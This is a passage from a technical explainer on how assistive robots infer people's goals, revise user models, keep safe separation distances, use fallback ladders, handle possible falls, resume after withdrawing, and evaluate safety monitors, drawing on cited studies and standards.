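| Door | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Door | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With a fixed goal, the robot is in effect estimating whether the person intended to leave from the start. Each kettle step divides the odds of "leave" against the kettle by 49, and each door step multiplies them by 61, so the first two door steps slightly more than cancel the two kettle steps. The third door step then makes "leave" by far the most probable goal.

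If the goal can change, the person may have wanted the kettle at first and only just decided to leave. Before every step, the chance that they have just chosen to leave is at least 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125, however many steps they have already taken toward the kettle. Just before the first step toward the door, the odds against leaving are therefore only about 77 to 1, compared with about 23,000 to 1 in the fixed-goal model.

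With the values used earlier for helping and asking, the fixed-goal robot still fills the kettle after the first door step, asks after the second and waits after the third. The robot that allows for changes asks after the first and waits after the second. It also recovers quickly from a stray step. If the person takes one step towards the door and then one towards the kettle, the probability of "leave" drops from 0.44 to 0.01. But this robot is less sure during ordinary visits, and needs to see three kettle steps instead of two before helping is better than asking.

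The modelled probability of switching goals can vary over time. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), it is 1/(t + 1) at step t, so it falls from one half after the first step to one fifth after the fourth. If the person never switches, this rule lowers the probability of the whole walk by a factor of at most t + 1. This reduction is small for a short walk, but a robot using the rule to watch someone all day would eventually assign very little probability to a change of goal.

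### Old evidence about a person who has learned something

Wu and colleagues found a similar lag in an experiment in which ten people played a warehouse manager on a web page. In each of 12 rounds, participants decided whether a box contained a particular kind of electrical waste. They could spend points to use four sensors, and had a table showing what the readings implied. For the first five rounds, the table left out radio frequencies for half of the participants and magnetic resonance imaging for the other half. After that, everyone received the complete table.

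The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one simulated user for each of the three tables. In every round, they compared a participant's choice of sensors and final decision with those of the simulated users to infer which table the participant was working from. The probabilities at the end of one round became the prior for the next. Average accuracy rose during the first five rounds, fell sharply in the sixth and then recovered. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the probabilities carried over from earlier rounds, which still favoured the old table.

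This is encouraging because the method tracked a change in people's knowledge using only which buttons they pressed. But the change came from an instruction, it was the same for everyone in a group, and the new table was one of three that the system already included. Harry would learn gradually, and might learn something that nobody had listed. The experiment measured how often the inference was right, but not how quickly an alarm could go off after a change or how often it would go off falsely. Wu and colleagues say the method is too slow for live use because it has to run many simulations in every round.

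### Is the larger model really better?

Adding a goal can only increase the range of behaviour that a model explains, so a robot needs a way to tell whether the addition is worth having. Bayesian model comparison does this by calculating how probable each model made the steps the person took:

P(steps | model) = sum over the model's goals of [ P(steps | goal) × P(goal) ]

Goal inference normally discards this denominator, which is the total probability of the observed steps under a model. The ratio of the two models' totals is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the steps favour one model over the other. The larger model is automatically penalised for its flexibility, because "leave" takes some starting probability from the other goals. On an ordinary visit of four kettle steps, the three-goal model scores 5 per cent lower than the two-goal model.

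With fixed goals, the Bayes factor for the larger model is only 1.1 after the two door steps and 10 after the third. If both models let goals change, it is already 36 after the second door step. The robot can multiply the factors from separate visits. Ten ordinary visits would multiply the total by 0.6, and one more visit like this one would more than offset that drop.

### Asking the person to teach a missing feature

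Adding more goals to a robot's model won't help if the robot has misunderstood how someone wants a task done. For example, if the person dislikes having cups carried over a laptop, the robot has to represent the distance between the cup and the laptop before it can learn how much that distance matters.

Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ask the person to teach the missing feature directly. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to somewhere well away from it. A neural network then learns a score that falls along each of these movements, called feature traces. For any two positions A and B on a trace, it uses the formula

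P(A has more of the feature than B) = exp(score of A) / [ exp(score of A) + exp(score of B) ]

and adjusts the scores so that the earlier position usually comes out higher. A trace with ten positions gives 45 such comparisons, which helps to explain why a few traces can be enough. Once the network has learned the score, the robot adds it to its existing features and estimates how much weight the person gives it.

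In tests with a real arm and with people using a simulated one, the method needed less data than learning the person's wishes from whole demonstrations, and what it learned carried over better to new situations. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks for traces when it detects that its features cannot explain a correction.

This takes considerable effort from the person. In the comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated person gave ten feature demonstrations for every missing feature before the robot started on the task. That much teaching may be reasonable for a robot that will carry cups in the same house for years, but not for one that meets a visitor once.

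*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) suggests that a person can also teach the robot by moving an object while the robot's own movement stays the same. If they slide the laptop out of the arm's path, only the laptop can explain the correction, whereas a push on the arm can change several features at once.

Sometimes the robot already has the right feature but too little evidence about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright while showing a robot how to carry it, and passes the laptop at various distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy to show it. To represent this, the researchers give every feature its own β:

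P(movement) ∝ exp( sum over features of [ β × weight × amount of the feature ] )

The weight is how much the person cares about the feature, and β is how consistently they attended to it. The formula contains only their product, so a weight near zero and a β near zero produce the same behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind would not show which of the two is near zero.

Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variances in simulated demonstrations that optimise the feature and in others that ignore it. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. Ten features give 1,024 possible sets, so a language model first estimates which features are likely to matter for the task. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations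 that take them into account.

In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot learned people's wishes significantly better from these questions than from random questions or more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The method chooses among features the robot already has, so it would not find a feature the robot lacks.

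### Searching for a better structure

The most demanding revision changes which hidden quantities the model contains and how they affect behaviour. For example, people are more likely to leave a kitchen once they have what they came for. A model with one fixed starting probability for "leave" cannot represent this without a new variable for whether the person has finished.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate part of this search. Their system uses a language model to propose the smallest model that might answer a question about someone's mind, starting with only the latest moment. As in Gelpí and colleagues' method, the language model also supplies the hypotheses and probabilities for Bayes' rule. The system then gives the model a score:

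score = − (entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

The system gives a higher score to a model that produces a confident answer with few variables, and α sets how much each extra variable lowers the score. If the score is too low, the system tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a model of another person's mind, and keeps whichever raises the score most. If none of them helps, it includes one earlier moment and tries again.

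AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly across five test sets, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o, the language model it was using, on its own. It scored 82.7 per cent when the researchers specified the structures by hand, so the automatic search lost very little accuracy. Considering only the latest moment made the answers clearly worse, while considering every moment also lowered accuracy and took more computation. Zhang and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that the system also outperformed large reasoning models and could support decisions as events unfolded.

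However, a robot should not use this score to decide whether its user model has failed, because the score increases with the model's certainty and doesn't measure how well the model predicted the person's behaviour. After two kettle steps and three door steps, the kitchen model without "leave" still gives the kettle a probability of 0.98. Its answer has an entropy of 0.09, compared with 0.32 for the model with "leave". Both models have one mental variable, the goal, so AutoToM would give the model without "leave" a better score, even though the steps were ten times more probable under the model with "leave". The score suits test questions, where one of the offered answers is right. When a person's behaviour departs from the model, the Bayes factor is a better guide, though AutoToM's search could still be useful for proposing model structures to compare.

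The search can also miss a relevant variable, and the language model's estimates are less reliable when several explanations are similar. Each question needs several calls to the language model, so this kind of revision should happen between visits.

### Revising too soon

A robot that revises its model after every surprise will soon build many chance actions into it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) warns that one correction is very little data compared with the number of features that might be missing. Two steps towards a door are also little evidence of a person's goal, because the person would take the same steps to reach the door, the light switch beside it or the coat on the hook.

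If the old model is right, the chance that a given rival ever reaches a Bayes factor of k against it is at most 1 in k. Requiring a factor of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false addition to 1 per cent for one candidate and 20 per cent for 20 candidates. These limits apply only to candidates chosen before the robot saw the steps, so if the robot invents a goal to explain Monday's visit, it should test that goal on Tuesday's.

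Until then, the robot can keep both models and average their predictions, weighted by how accurate each has been. It can also remove an added goal that nobody pursues for several months. In the meantime, it needs a safe way to behave around the person.

Revising a model can also do harm if the system discards information it already had. Jha and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed a road with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle, something unknown and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it never predicted that path correctly. A kitchen robot that switches to a new user model should therefore keep the person's recorded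 steps and score them again under the new model.

### Behaviour the robot caused

A robot can revise its model wrongly because of behaviour that its own actions caused. Suppose people step towards the door on 2 of 50 visits when the robot's arm is still, and on 15 of 50 when it is moving. A robot that pooled these visits would count 17 apparent attempts to leave. It might then make "leave" much more probable for everyone, even though most of the 17 people were only making way for the arm.

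A record of the robot's own movements helps here too, because the model can use both the person's goal and the robot's movement to predict each step. The robot can then learn about goals mainly from visits when it kept still. If it has few such visits, it may have to keep still on purpose occasionally.

A network trained to recognise goals from examples of people working alone may do badly once a robot starts fetching things for them, because the room then changes in ways that its training data didn't include. *NOPA* deals with this by giving its network only the first and current states of the room. This makes the network less sensitive to who moved what, but it also discards the order of the person's actions, which could help to identify the goal.

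### Letting the person see and correct the model

People can't correct what a robot has inferred about them if they can't see it, and they may not realise that anything needs correcting. The person who moved out of the arm's way, for example, would notice only that the robot had stopped offering tea.

Gena proposes that a robot should keep explicit hypotheses about a person's mind and revise them from one meeting to the next. Preferences and habits remain in the model as evidence for or against these hypotheses. Because the robot acts on named hypotheses, it can explain what it did and why it revised a hypothesis. Gena warns that the robot may read too much into behaviour, intrude on someone's privacy or become too sure of a guess. She therefore calls for cautious updates, openness about what the robot has inferred and why, and a way for people to challenge those inferences.

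Her paper contains no test of the proposal, though an implementation is under way. She suggests judging such a system by how well it predicts, but also by whether its account of a person stays coherent over time, its revisions are plausible and its explanations help. The closest evidence so far comes from Merker and colleagues, whose robot told people which features it was unsure about and got better demonstrations. This result supports showing people a small, relevant part of the model when they can act on it, but it does not establish that they would read a full list of the robot's hypotheses about them or find the errors in it.

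A person's correction is also evidence that the robot has to interpret. If the user in Gena's medication example says they have taken the pill, this confirms that they believe it, but they could be mistaken. The robot should correct its model of their belief straight away, but check the pill box before changing its record of the medication.

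## Reducing interaction when the model cannot be trusted

Revising a user model can take several visits, and the robot has to behave sensibly in the meantime. It can reduce interaction in several ways, from slowing its arm to stopping altogether. Each response has a drawback and is safe only under conditions that the designer has to check.

| Response | What triggers it | What it costs | What must hold for it to be safe |
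|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the predictions | Confidence in the model falls | Longer routes and more waiting | The planner must not read a thinly spread prediction as low risk everywhere |
| Slow down and keep more distance | The person could reach the arm before it stops | Slower work | The robot knows its braking distance and detects the person in time |
| Stop offering help | Help is more likely to be wrong than useful | The person goes without | The person can manage alone |
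| Ask | Several explanations remain plausible and call for different actions | An interruption and a delay | The person can understand and answer, and the robot can safely wait |
| Hand over to a person | Asking has not settled the matter, or a mistake would be serious | Somebody else's time | Somebody is available and has time to act |
| Stop | No other action is safe | The task, and perhaps a blocked path | The robot can stop from where it is and does no harm by staying there |

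The first condition guards against rules like the drone planner's 1 per cent rule. The order runs roughly from mild to drastic, but a robot can skip steps. For example, an arm about to hit somebody's hand should stop at once.

### Worst-case prediction and the freezing robot

A robot that can no longer rely on its model of a person can fall back on the much weaker assumption that the person's speed is limited. Worst-case prediction treats every place the person could reach as a place they might be. It assumes nothing about the person's goals or beliefs, so it remains valid if they change their mind.

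Safety calculations often assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so after three seconds a person could be anywhere within 4.8 metres of where they started. Someone in the middle of a kitchen measuring four metres by three could reach any corner in under 1.6 seconds. If the robot needs three seconds to fill the kettle, it can't find a movement certain to stay clear of them, so it never starts filling it.

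In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in crowds. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stays put, although a usable path generally exists. They argued that predicting each person more accurately would not solve the problem, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly.

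That remedy relies on people cooperating, and someone who has just behaved in a way the model does not cover may not cooperate. A robot could assume cooperation only while people behave as expected. Tian and colleagues' car works similarly, guarding against every possible manoeuvre only when a driver fits none of the roles in its model.

The robot can also shorten the period over which it has to plan for the worst case. If it can always stop within about half a second, it only has to stay far enough away to stop before the person reaches it, and to check this many times a second. It doesn't need a guarantee that the next three seconds will be clear. Industrial robots that share space with people already work this way, using a method called speed and separation monitoring.

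### How much distance the robot needs

The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance. Sh is how far the person could move toward the robot while it reacts and brakes, Sr is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Ss is its braking distance. C allows for how far a body part can intrude into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

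Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use values that suit a worked example. The person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, while the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. They also keep a minimum distance of 0.25 metres, which can stand here for C, Zd and Zr together. Suppose the kitchen arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second. It needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so the person has 0.55 seconds to approach:

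Sh = 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 m

Sr = 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m

Ss = 1² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m

Sp = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 m

| Speed of the arm | Person's approach | Arm's reaction and braking | Margin | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.13 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| Almost 0 | 0.24 m | 0 | 0.25 m | 0.49 m |

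If the robot could rely on a prediction that the person would stand still, 0.60 metres would be enough at full speed. Without one, it needs another 0.88 metres in case the person approaches. Slowing down reduces this extra distance, because a slower arm stops sooner and so leaves the person less time to approach.

A robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), speed falls linearly from normal at the edge of an outer warning field to zero at the edge of an inner protective field. With those edges at 1.5 and 0.5 metres, the kitchen arm would move at half its normal speed when the person was a metre away. It would also satisfy the formula at every distance between the two edges.

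*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that functional safety standards require the separation distance to be calculated from worst-case reaction times. If the kitchen robot's vision software usually responds in 0.15 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, the required distance at full speed grows from 1.48 to 2.39 metres. Large neural networks with irregular running times are therefore poorly suited to this role.

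The person's speed is also an assumption. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With that study's other inputs and steady braking, the formula gives a distance of about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at the usual speed of 1.6 metres per second. The shorter distance is meant to cover the worst case, but it doesn't account for a hand that moves forward faster than 0.8 metres per second.

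The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes most of the 2016 specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and report that the separation formulas are in Annex L of Part 2. That annex is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the standard for this kind of monitoring must use it.

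ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults, so it does not cover a home kitchen. Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1 also excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home. The designer of a home robot can use the standard's calculations but has to reconsider the values that go into them. For example, a child running at 3 metres per second would raise the distance at full speed to 2.25 metres.

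Keeping this much distance can greatly reduce how much work a robot does. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm doing pick-and-place work for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements had been recorded. Under the standard speed limit, the arm ran at 15 per cent of its normal speed on average and completed 41 laps. It completed 994 laps with a controller that predicted the closest approach from the person's measured acceleration and could leave the planned path.

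That controller strayed far from its path, and a second version cut the average path error by 63 per cent. The large gain in laps may be only partly due to better prediction, because the robot was also free to go round the person. When the second version finds no safe movement, it brakes as hard as it can, which helps only if stopping is safe.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

The separation formula treats a stationary robot as harmless. This is reasonable for an empty gripper on a fixed arm, but not for an arm that stops halfway through pouring boiling water or has trapped somebody's hand against the counter. A walking humanoid falls over if an emergency stop cuts its power, so it has to keep moving until it reaches a stable pose.

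Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position. They define this as the probability that a fixed stopping routine brings the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limit.

To estimate whether a humanoid's stopping routine would work at a given moment, researchers recorded the robot fetching an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it elsewhere. They replayed moments from these runs in a simulator, started the routine at each one and noted whether it worked. They then trained a neural network to predict the result. Most moments are easy cases, so they sampled more densely where the network made large errors. In simulation, the network recognised 87.9 per cent of the unsafe moments when trained on about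 7,300 samples chosen this way, compared with 78.3 per cent for a similar number spread evenly.

The danger was greatest while the robot was picking things up and putting them down. In the simulations, failures typically came from the robot's upper body hitting something while its legs were still, so a fixed arm could have the same problem.

The designer chooses how cautious the monitor should be. These are results from simulation:

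| Setting | Safe moments recognised | Unsafe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| Intermediate | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Least cautious | 98.9% | 81.5% |

At its most cautious setting, the monitor wrongly flags more than a third of the moments from which the robot could stop. Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99 per cent of unsafe moments satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability for safety functions. But the grade applies to the whole safety function, including its sensors and computers, so a network's accuracy on simulated moments can't establish it.

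In five new runs on the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1 per cent of unsafe moments and 70.0 per cent of safe ones. When the researchers raised the floor's friction in simulation, it identified 74.7 per cent of unsafe moments, down from 88.8 per cent, because a robot that brakes hard on a high-friction floor can tip over its feet.

The monitor is most useful before the robot gets into trouble, because it can trigger a stop while stopping still works. After that, stopping is the wrong response, so Sun and colleagues suggest a second routine that first steers the robot back to a position from which it can stop. The kitchen robot could apply the same idea by pouring only when it has a clear spot to set the kettle down.

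Continuing to move can be worse than stopping, too. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. According to Cruise's recall report the following month, the software classified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her forward, when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible fallback for most faults, but it failed here because the choice of fallback still depended on the car classifying the situation correctly.

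### Fallback ladders

A fallback ladder is an ordered list of responses prepared in advance. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, give one with four rungs, which the robot tries in turn when none of its candidate actions passes a safety check:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified beforehand.
2. Recover, by reversing briefly to the last position from which a safe action existed.
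3. Replan, with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take remote control and saving the recordings for later analysis.

The robot stops first because the other responses take time. A remote operator who needs 20 seconds to study the camera images can't prevent a collision when the robot's arm is half a second away from somebody's hand. To keep stopping possible, the safety check rejects any movement that would end where the robot could not brake safely. The check contains no learned parts, so predictions can only affect which of the permitted actions the robot chooses.

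Zhong and colleagues advise designers to report how often the robot reaches each rung, alongside its collisions. Otherwise a robot that hardly moves looks excellent. Their simulated results, from 600 runs of each version with no people present, show why:

| Version | Task completed | Collisions | Got stuck | Used the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Safety check only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
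| Safety check and learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Safety check and random choice of action | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The robot that chose at random would look much better than the one with no safety check if judged on collisions alone, although it completed far fewer tasks. But even in this study, the reporting does not fully meet the study's own recommendations, because the results table gives one overall figure for the ladder instead of separate counts, which would be more informative. If the kitchen robot asked for help three times as often in March as in February, its model of the household might be out of date, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

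Some fallbacks depend on the surroundings, and working them out can take too long in an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does the slow part in advance. While a drone flies normally, a model that handles images and text looks for places to land, such as empty flat roofs, and the drone stores their coordinates. Language models also list kinds of danger, such as being near people or high temperatures. When an alarm goes off, a fast planner finds a route to a stored place and avoids anything that resembles a listed danger.

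On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised dangerous and safe descriptions with an average accuracy of 90 per cent. Accuracy was 66 per cent with a different model for comparing texts, so a designer would have to test the choice of model on the robot's own surroundings. The kitchen robot could use the same method to keep an up-to-date list of clear places for a hot kettle.

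### Holding back and asking

When a kitchen robot cannot trust its model of a person making tea, not offering help is usually the safest response. The robot should stop offering when the expected value of helping falls below that of waiting. It can still respond to direct requests, because it then doesn't have to infer what the person wants from their steps.

Asking the person makes sense when their behaviour has several plausible interpretations that call for different actions by the robot. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a rule with a method called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next actions for the robot, plus a "not listed here" option, and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option above a threshold, acts if only one remains and asks a person if several do.

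Conformal prediction sets the threshold, as it does for the alarm, but using situations in which the right option is known. The kept options then include the right one in, for example, 95 per cent of new situations of the same kind.

Suppose this gives the kitchen robot a threshold of 0.10. After one kettle step, the cupboard is still at 0.12, so the robot asks. After two steps, only the kettle remains, so the robot helps.

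The steps toward the door do not make the robot ask, because its rule responds only to uncertainty in the probabilities it receives. If "steps at random" is added to the list of explanations, the robot asks after the first step toward the door. After the second, that is the only explanation above the threshold, so the robot keeps out of the way.

Later methods aim to have the robot ask fewer and better questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac have the language model consult written explanations of similar past cases before it assesses how ambiguous an instruction is. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), Lidard, Pham and colleagues have the robot predict what a person intends and ask for help when it can't otherwise keep the expected harm from a wrong guess below a set limit. This suits a user model better, because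 the robot doesn't need to ask when it is unsure between two harmless actions.

A departure can break these guarantees, just as it can break the alarm's. The guarantees also assume that the person answers correctly. A distracted person may say yes just to end the conversation, and a confused person may not know the answer.

### When withdrawal would harm the person

Suppose the person in the kitchen is 85 and lives alone, and instead of walking to the door they go down beside the counter and stay there. The user model does not include this behaviour, so the alarm goes off. An ordinary ladder of reduced interaction would then have the robot stop, stay back and offer no help, which could leave an injured person on the floor.

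In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor, and summoning help*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 53 were unable to get up after at least one fall, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. Lying on the floor for a long time was strongly associated with serious injury and admission to hospital. Many participants had call alarms, but most of those who lay for a long time had not used them.

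A care robot should therefore rely less on its model of the person but give the person more attention, even though reliance and attention usually go together.

The case for approaching is that the robot can learn much more from nearby. It can see whether the person is moving and hear a weak voice, and it can also bring a telephone within reach. If the person has only knelt to look for a spoon, the robot will find that out quickly and nobody else needs to know.

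But the robot would be moving towards someone whose behaviour it has just failed to predict, and who may be unable to get out of its way. Its approach may frighten a confused person. Approaching seems justified only if the robot can learn or bring something useful, moves too slowly to injure the person, and stops out of their reach. It should not try to lift anyone unless its makers designed and tested it for that.

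The robot can call a relative or nurse, who can judge an unfamiliar situation and act on it, and the call does not depend on the user model being right. The main drawback is false alarms, which take up other people's time, intrude on the user's privacy and may lead relatives to ignore later calls.

A robot that detects a possible fall can avoid most false alarms by asking the person aloud whether they are fine before it calls for help. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such alarms are real falls. Calling immediately would produce 980 needless calls. Suppose also that 95 per cent of people who are fine say so clearly within half a minute, and that 5 per cent of those who need help wrongly say they are fine. If the robot calls whenever it gets no clear reassurance, it makes 49 needless calls and still reports 19 of the 20 falls.

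The robot should look again a minute later and call for help if the person is still on the floor, whatever they said. This matters most for people with dementia. In Fleming and Brayne's study, cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor.

Confusion without a fall is harder to recognise. Somebody who opens the same cupboard six times may be confused or may be looking for something. The robot can reasonably start by asking a simple question, then call someone if the answer makes no sense or the behaviour is dangerous, such as leaving the house in nightclothes in winter. The person should decide while they are well whom the robot may call and what it may say.

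### Chatbots that restrict or end a conversation

Companies that run chatbots face a similar choice when a user seems to be a child or in distress. OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply its restrictions for teenagers when the estimate was uncertain. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the system in use, including how adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age and regain full access. Character.AI, which offers chats with invented characters, went further in October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then.

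Some companies do not want their systems to withdraw when a user is in distress. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Anthropic let its models end persistently abusive conversations as a last resort, but told them not to when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Contacting someone, like a care robot's call, protects the user only if the system has recognised the danger and there is someone suitable to contact.

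### Resuming

A robot that has withdrawn needs a rule for starting again. If it stops and resumes at the same confidence threshold, small changes in its confidence will make it stop and start repeatedly. People find such a robot hard to predict and may reach past its arm just as it starts to move.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to withdraw and a stricter one to resume. A thermostat does the same when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Suppose the kitchen robot withdraws when the probability that β = 0 rises above 0.5 and resumes only when it falls below 0.1. It discounts old evidence as before, with ε = 0.1. After a long run of kettle steps, the person starts to wander:

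| Step | Probability that β = 0 | Arm with one threshold at 0.5 | Arm with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.64 | Stops | Stops |
| Kettle | 0.39 | Moves | Stays still |
| Kettle | 0.21 | Moves | Stays still |
| Door | 0.87 | Stops | Stays still |
| Kettle | 0.65 | Stays still | Stays still |
| Kettle | 0.40 | Moves | Stays still |
| Door | 0.94 | Stops | Stays still |

With one threshold, the arm starts moving twice, and each time another door step soon follows. With two thresholds, it would not move again until the person had taken five kettle steps in a row after the last door step. But when the first door step was only a detour, the arm with two thresholds resumes after four kettle steps instead of one.

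A minimum wait helps when the probability isn't enough to decide whether to resume. The alarm may have come from an intermittent camera fault, or from somebody pacing on the phone, who will walk normally for a few steps and then turn. Waiting ten seconds also gives the robot time to compare its sensors or test another explanation. Each time the alarm goes off again soon after the robot resumes, the robot can double the wait.

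Time alone should not restore the robot's confidence in its model of the person. If the person walks out of view, the discounting moves the probability that β = 0 back towards its starting value of 0.5, which is still too high for the robot to resume interaction. The robot can work in an empty room, but it should start cautiously when the person comes back.

The robot should also resume interaction gradually. It can first move slowly at a distance, then at normal speed, and only then offer help. Parma and colleagues' second controller does something similar by limiting how quickly the arm can speed up after a safety event.

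After a serious event, such as a trapped hand, the robot should not restart based on a probability alone. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 defines a start and restart interlock, a safety function that prevents a machine from starting again on its own. A home robot could similarly stay stopped until the person presses a button, placed where they can see the whole arm.

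## Testing the monitor and arguing that it is safe

Before the kitchen robot works in people's homes, somebody has to judge whether its alarm and fallbacks are good enough. A demonstration in which the robot stops for one surprising step is weak evidence, because it might also stop whenever someone walks round a chair, or fail to stop when the next person does something surprising. That person needs measurements from many departures from the model, and an argument for why the results should hold in ordinary use.

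### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a poor system could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Group predictions by their stated probability, and count how often each group came true | It always predicts the long-run average |
| False alarms per hour | Count alarms during ordinary behaviour, and divide by the hours with a person present | Its alarm never goes off |
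| Detection delay | Time from the start of a departure to the alarm | It detects only the most obvious departures |
| Missed departures | Share of departures that end without an alarm | Its alarm goes off constantly |
| Harm after a departure | Count collisions, near misses and wrong help after the departure began | It hardly ever moves |
| Time lost to withdrawal | Share of working time that the robot spends stopped, slowed or waiting | It never withdraws |

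A model can be perfectly calibrated without using any information about what the person is doing. For example, if people go to the kettle on 60 per cent of visits, the model can give the kettle a probability of 60 per cent every time. Better forecasts do not establish safety. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) warns that its results are not evidence of fewer crashes, because the study measured forecasting errors and not what a vehicle would do with the forecasts.

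The average detection delay depends heavily on how the tester counts misses. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which deals with monitors for robot task failures, averages the detection time over only the failures that the monitor caught. *ReAP* (2026) counts a missed failure as if the alarm had come at the end of the run. Suppose a departure begins at the start of each of ten visits, and each visit lasts ten seconds. One alarm catches all ten departures after three seconds, and a second alarm catches five after one second and misses the rest. The second alarm's average delay is 1 second if the misses are left out and 5.5 seconds if they are counted as in *ReAP*, while the first alarm's is 3 seconds either way.

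False alarms and misses also need to be judged together. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a requirement state the acceptable false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, since "a robust detector" gives a developer no specific target. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector that caught 99 per cent of a robot's erratic failures. Combined with a model that handles images and text, it caught every failure, including those where the robot merely stopped making progress, but false alarms rose to 13 per cent. In a kitchen with 20 visits a day, that rate would mean two or three false alarms daily.

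### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A tester can compare what happens after an alarm with what would have happened without it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robot arms. They saved the full state of the simulation at regular intervals, then returned to the same moment many times and either let the robot carry on or ran a scripted recovery. They separately calculated the penalty for stopping and restarting.

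Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, needless restarts would outweigh its savings once it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. The real monitors passed on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in the 15 comparisons of cost, none did better than never intervening.

A simplified version of their formula works for the kitchen:

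break-even false-alarm rate = [ p / (1 − p) ] × share of departures caught × saving per caught departure / cost of a false alarm

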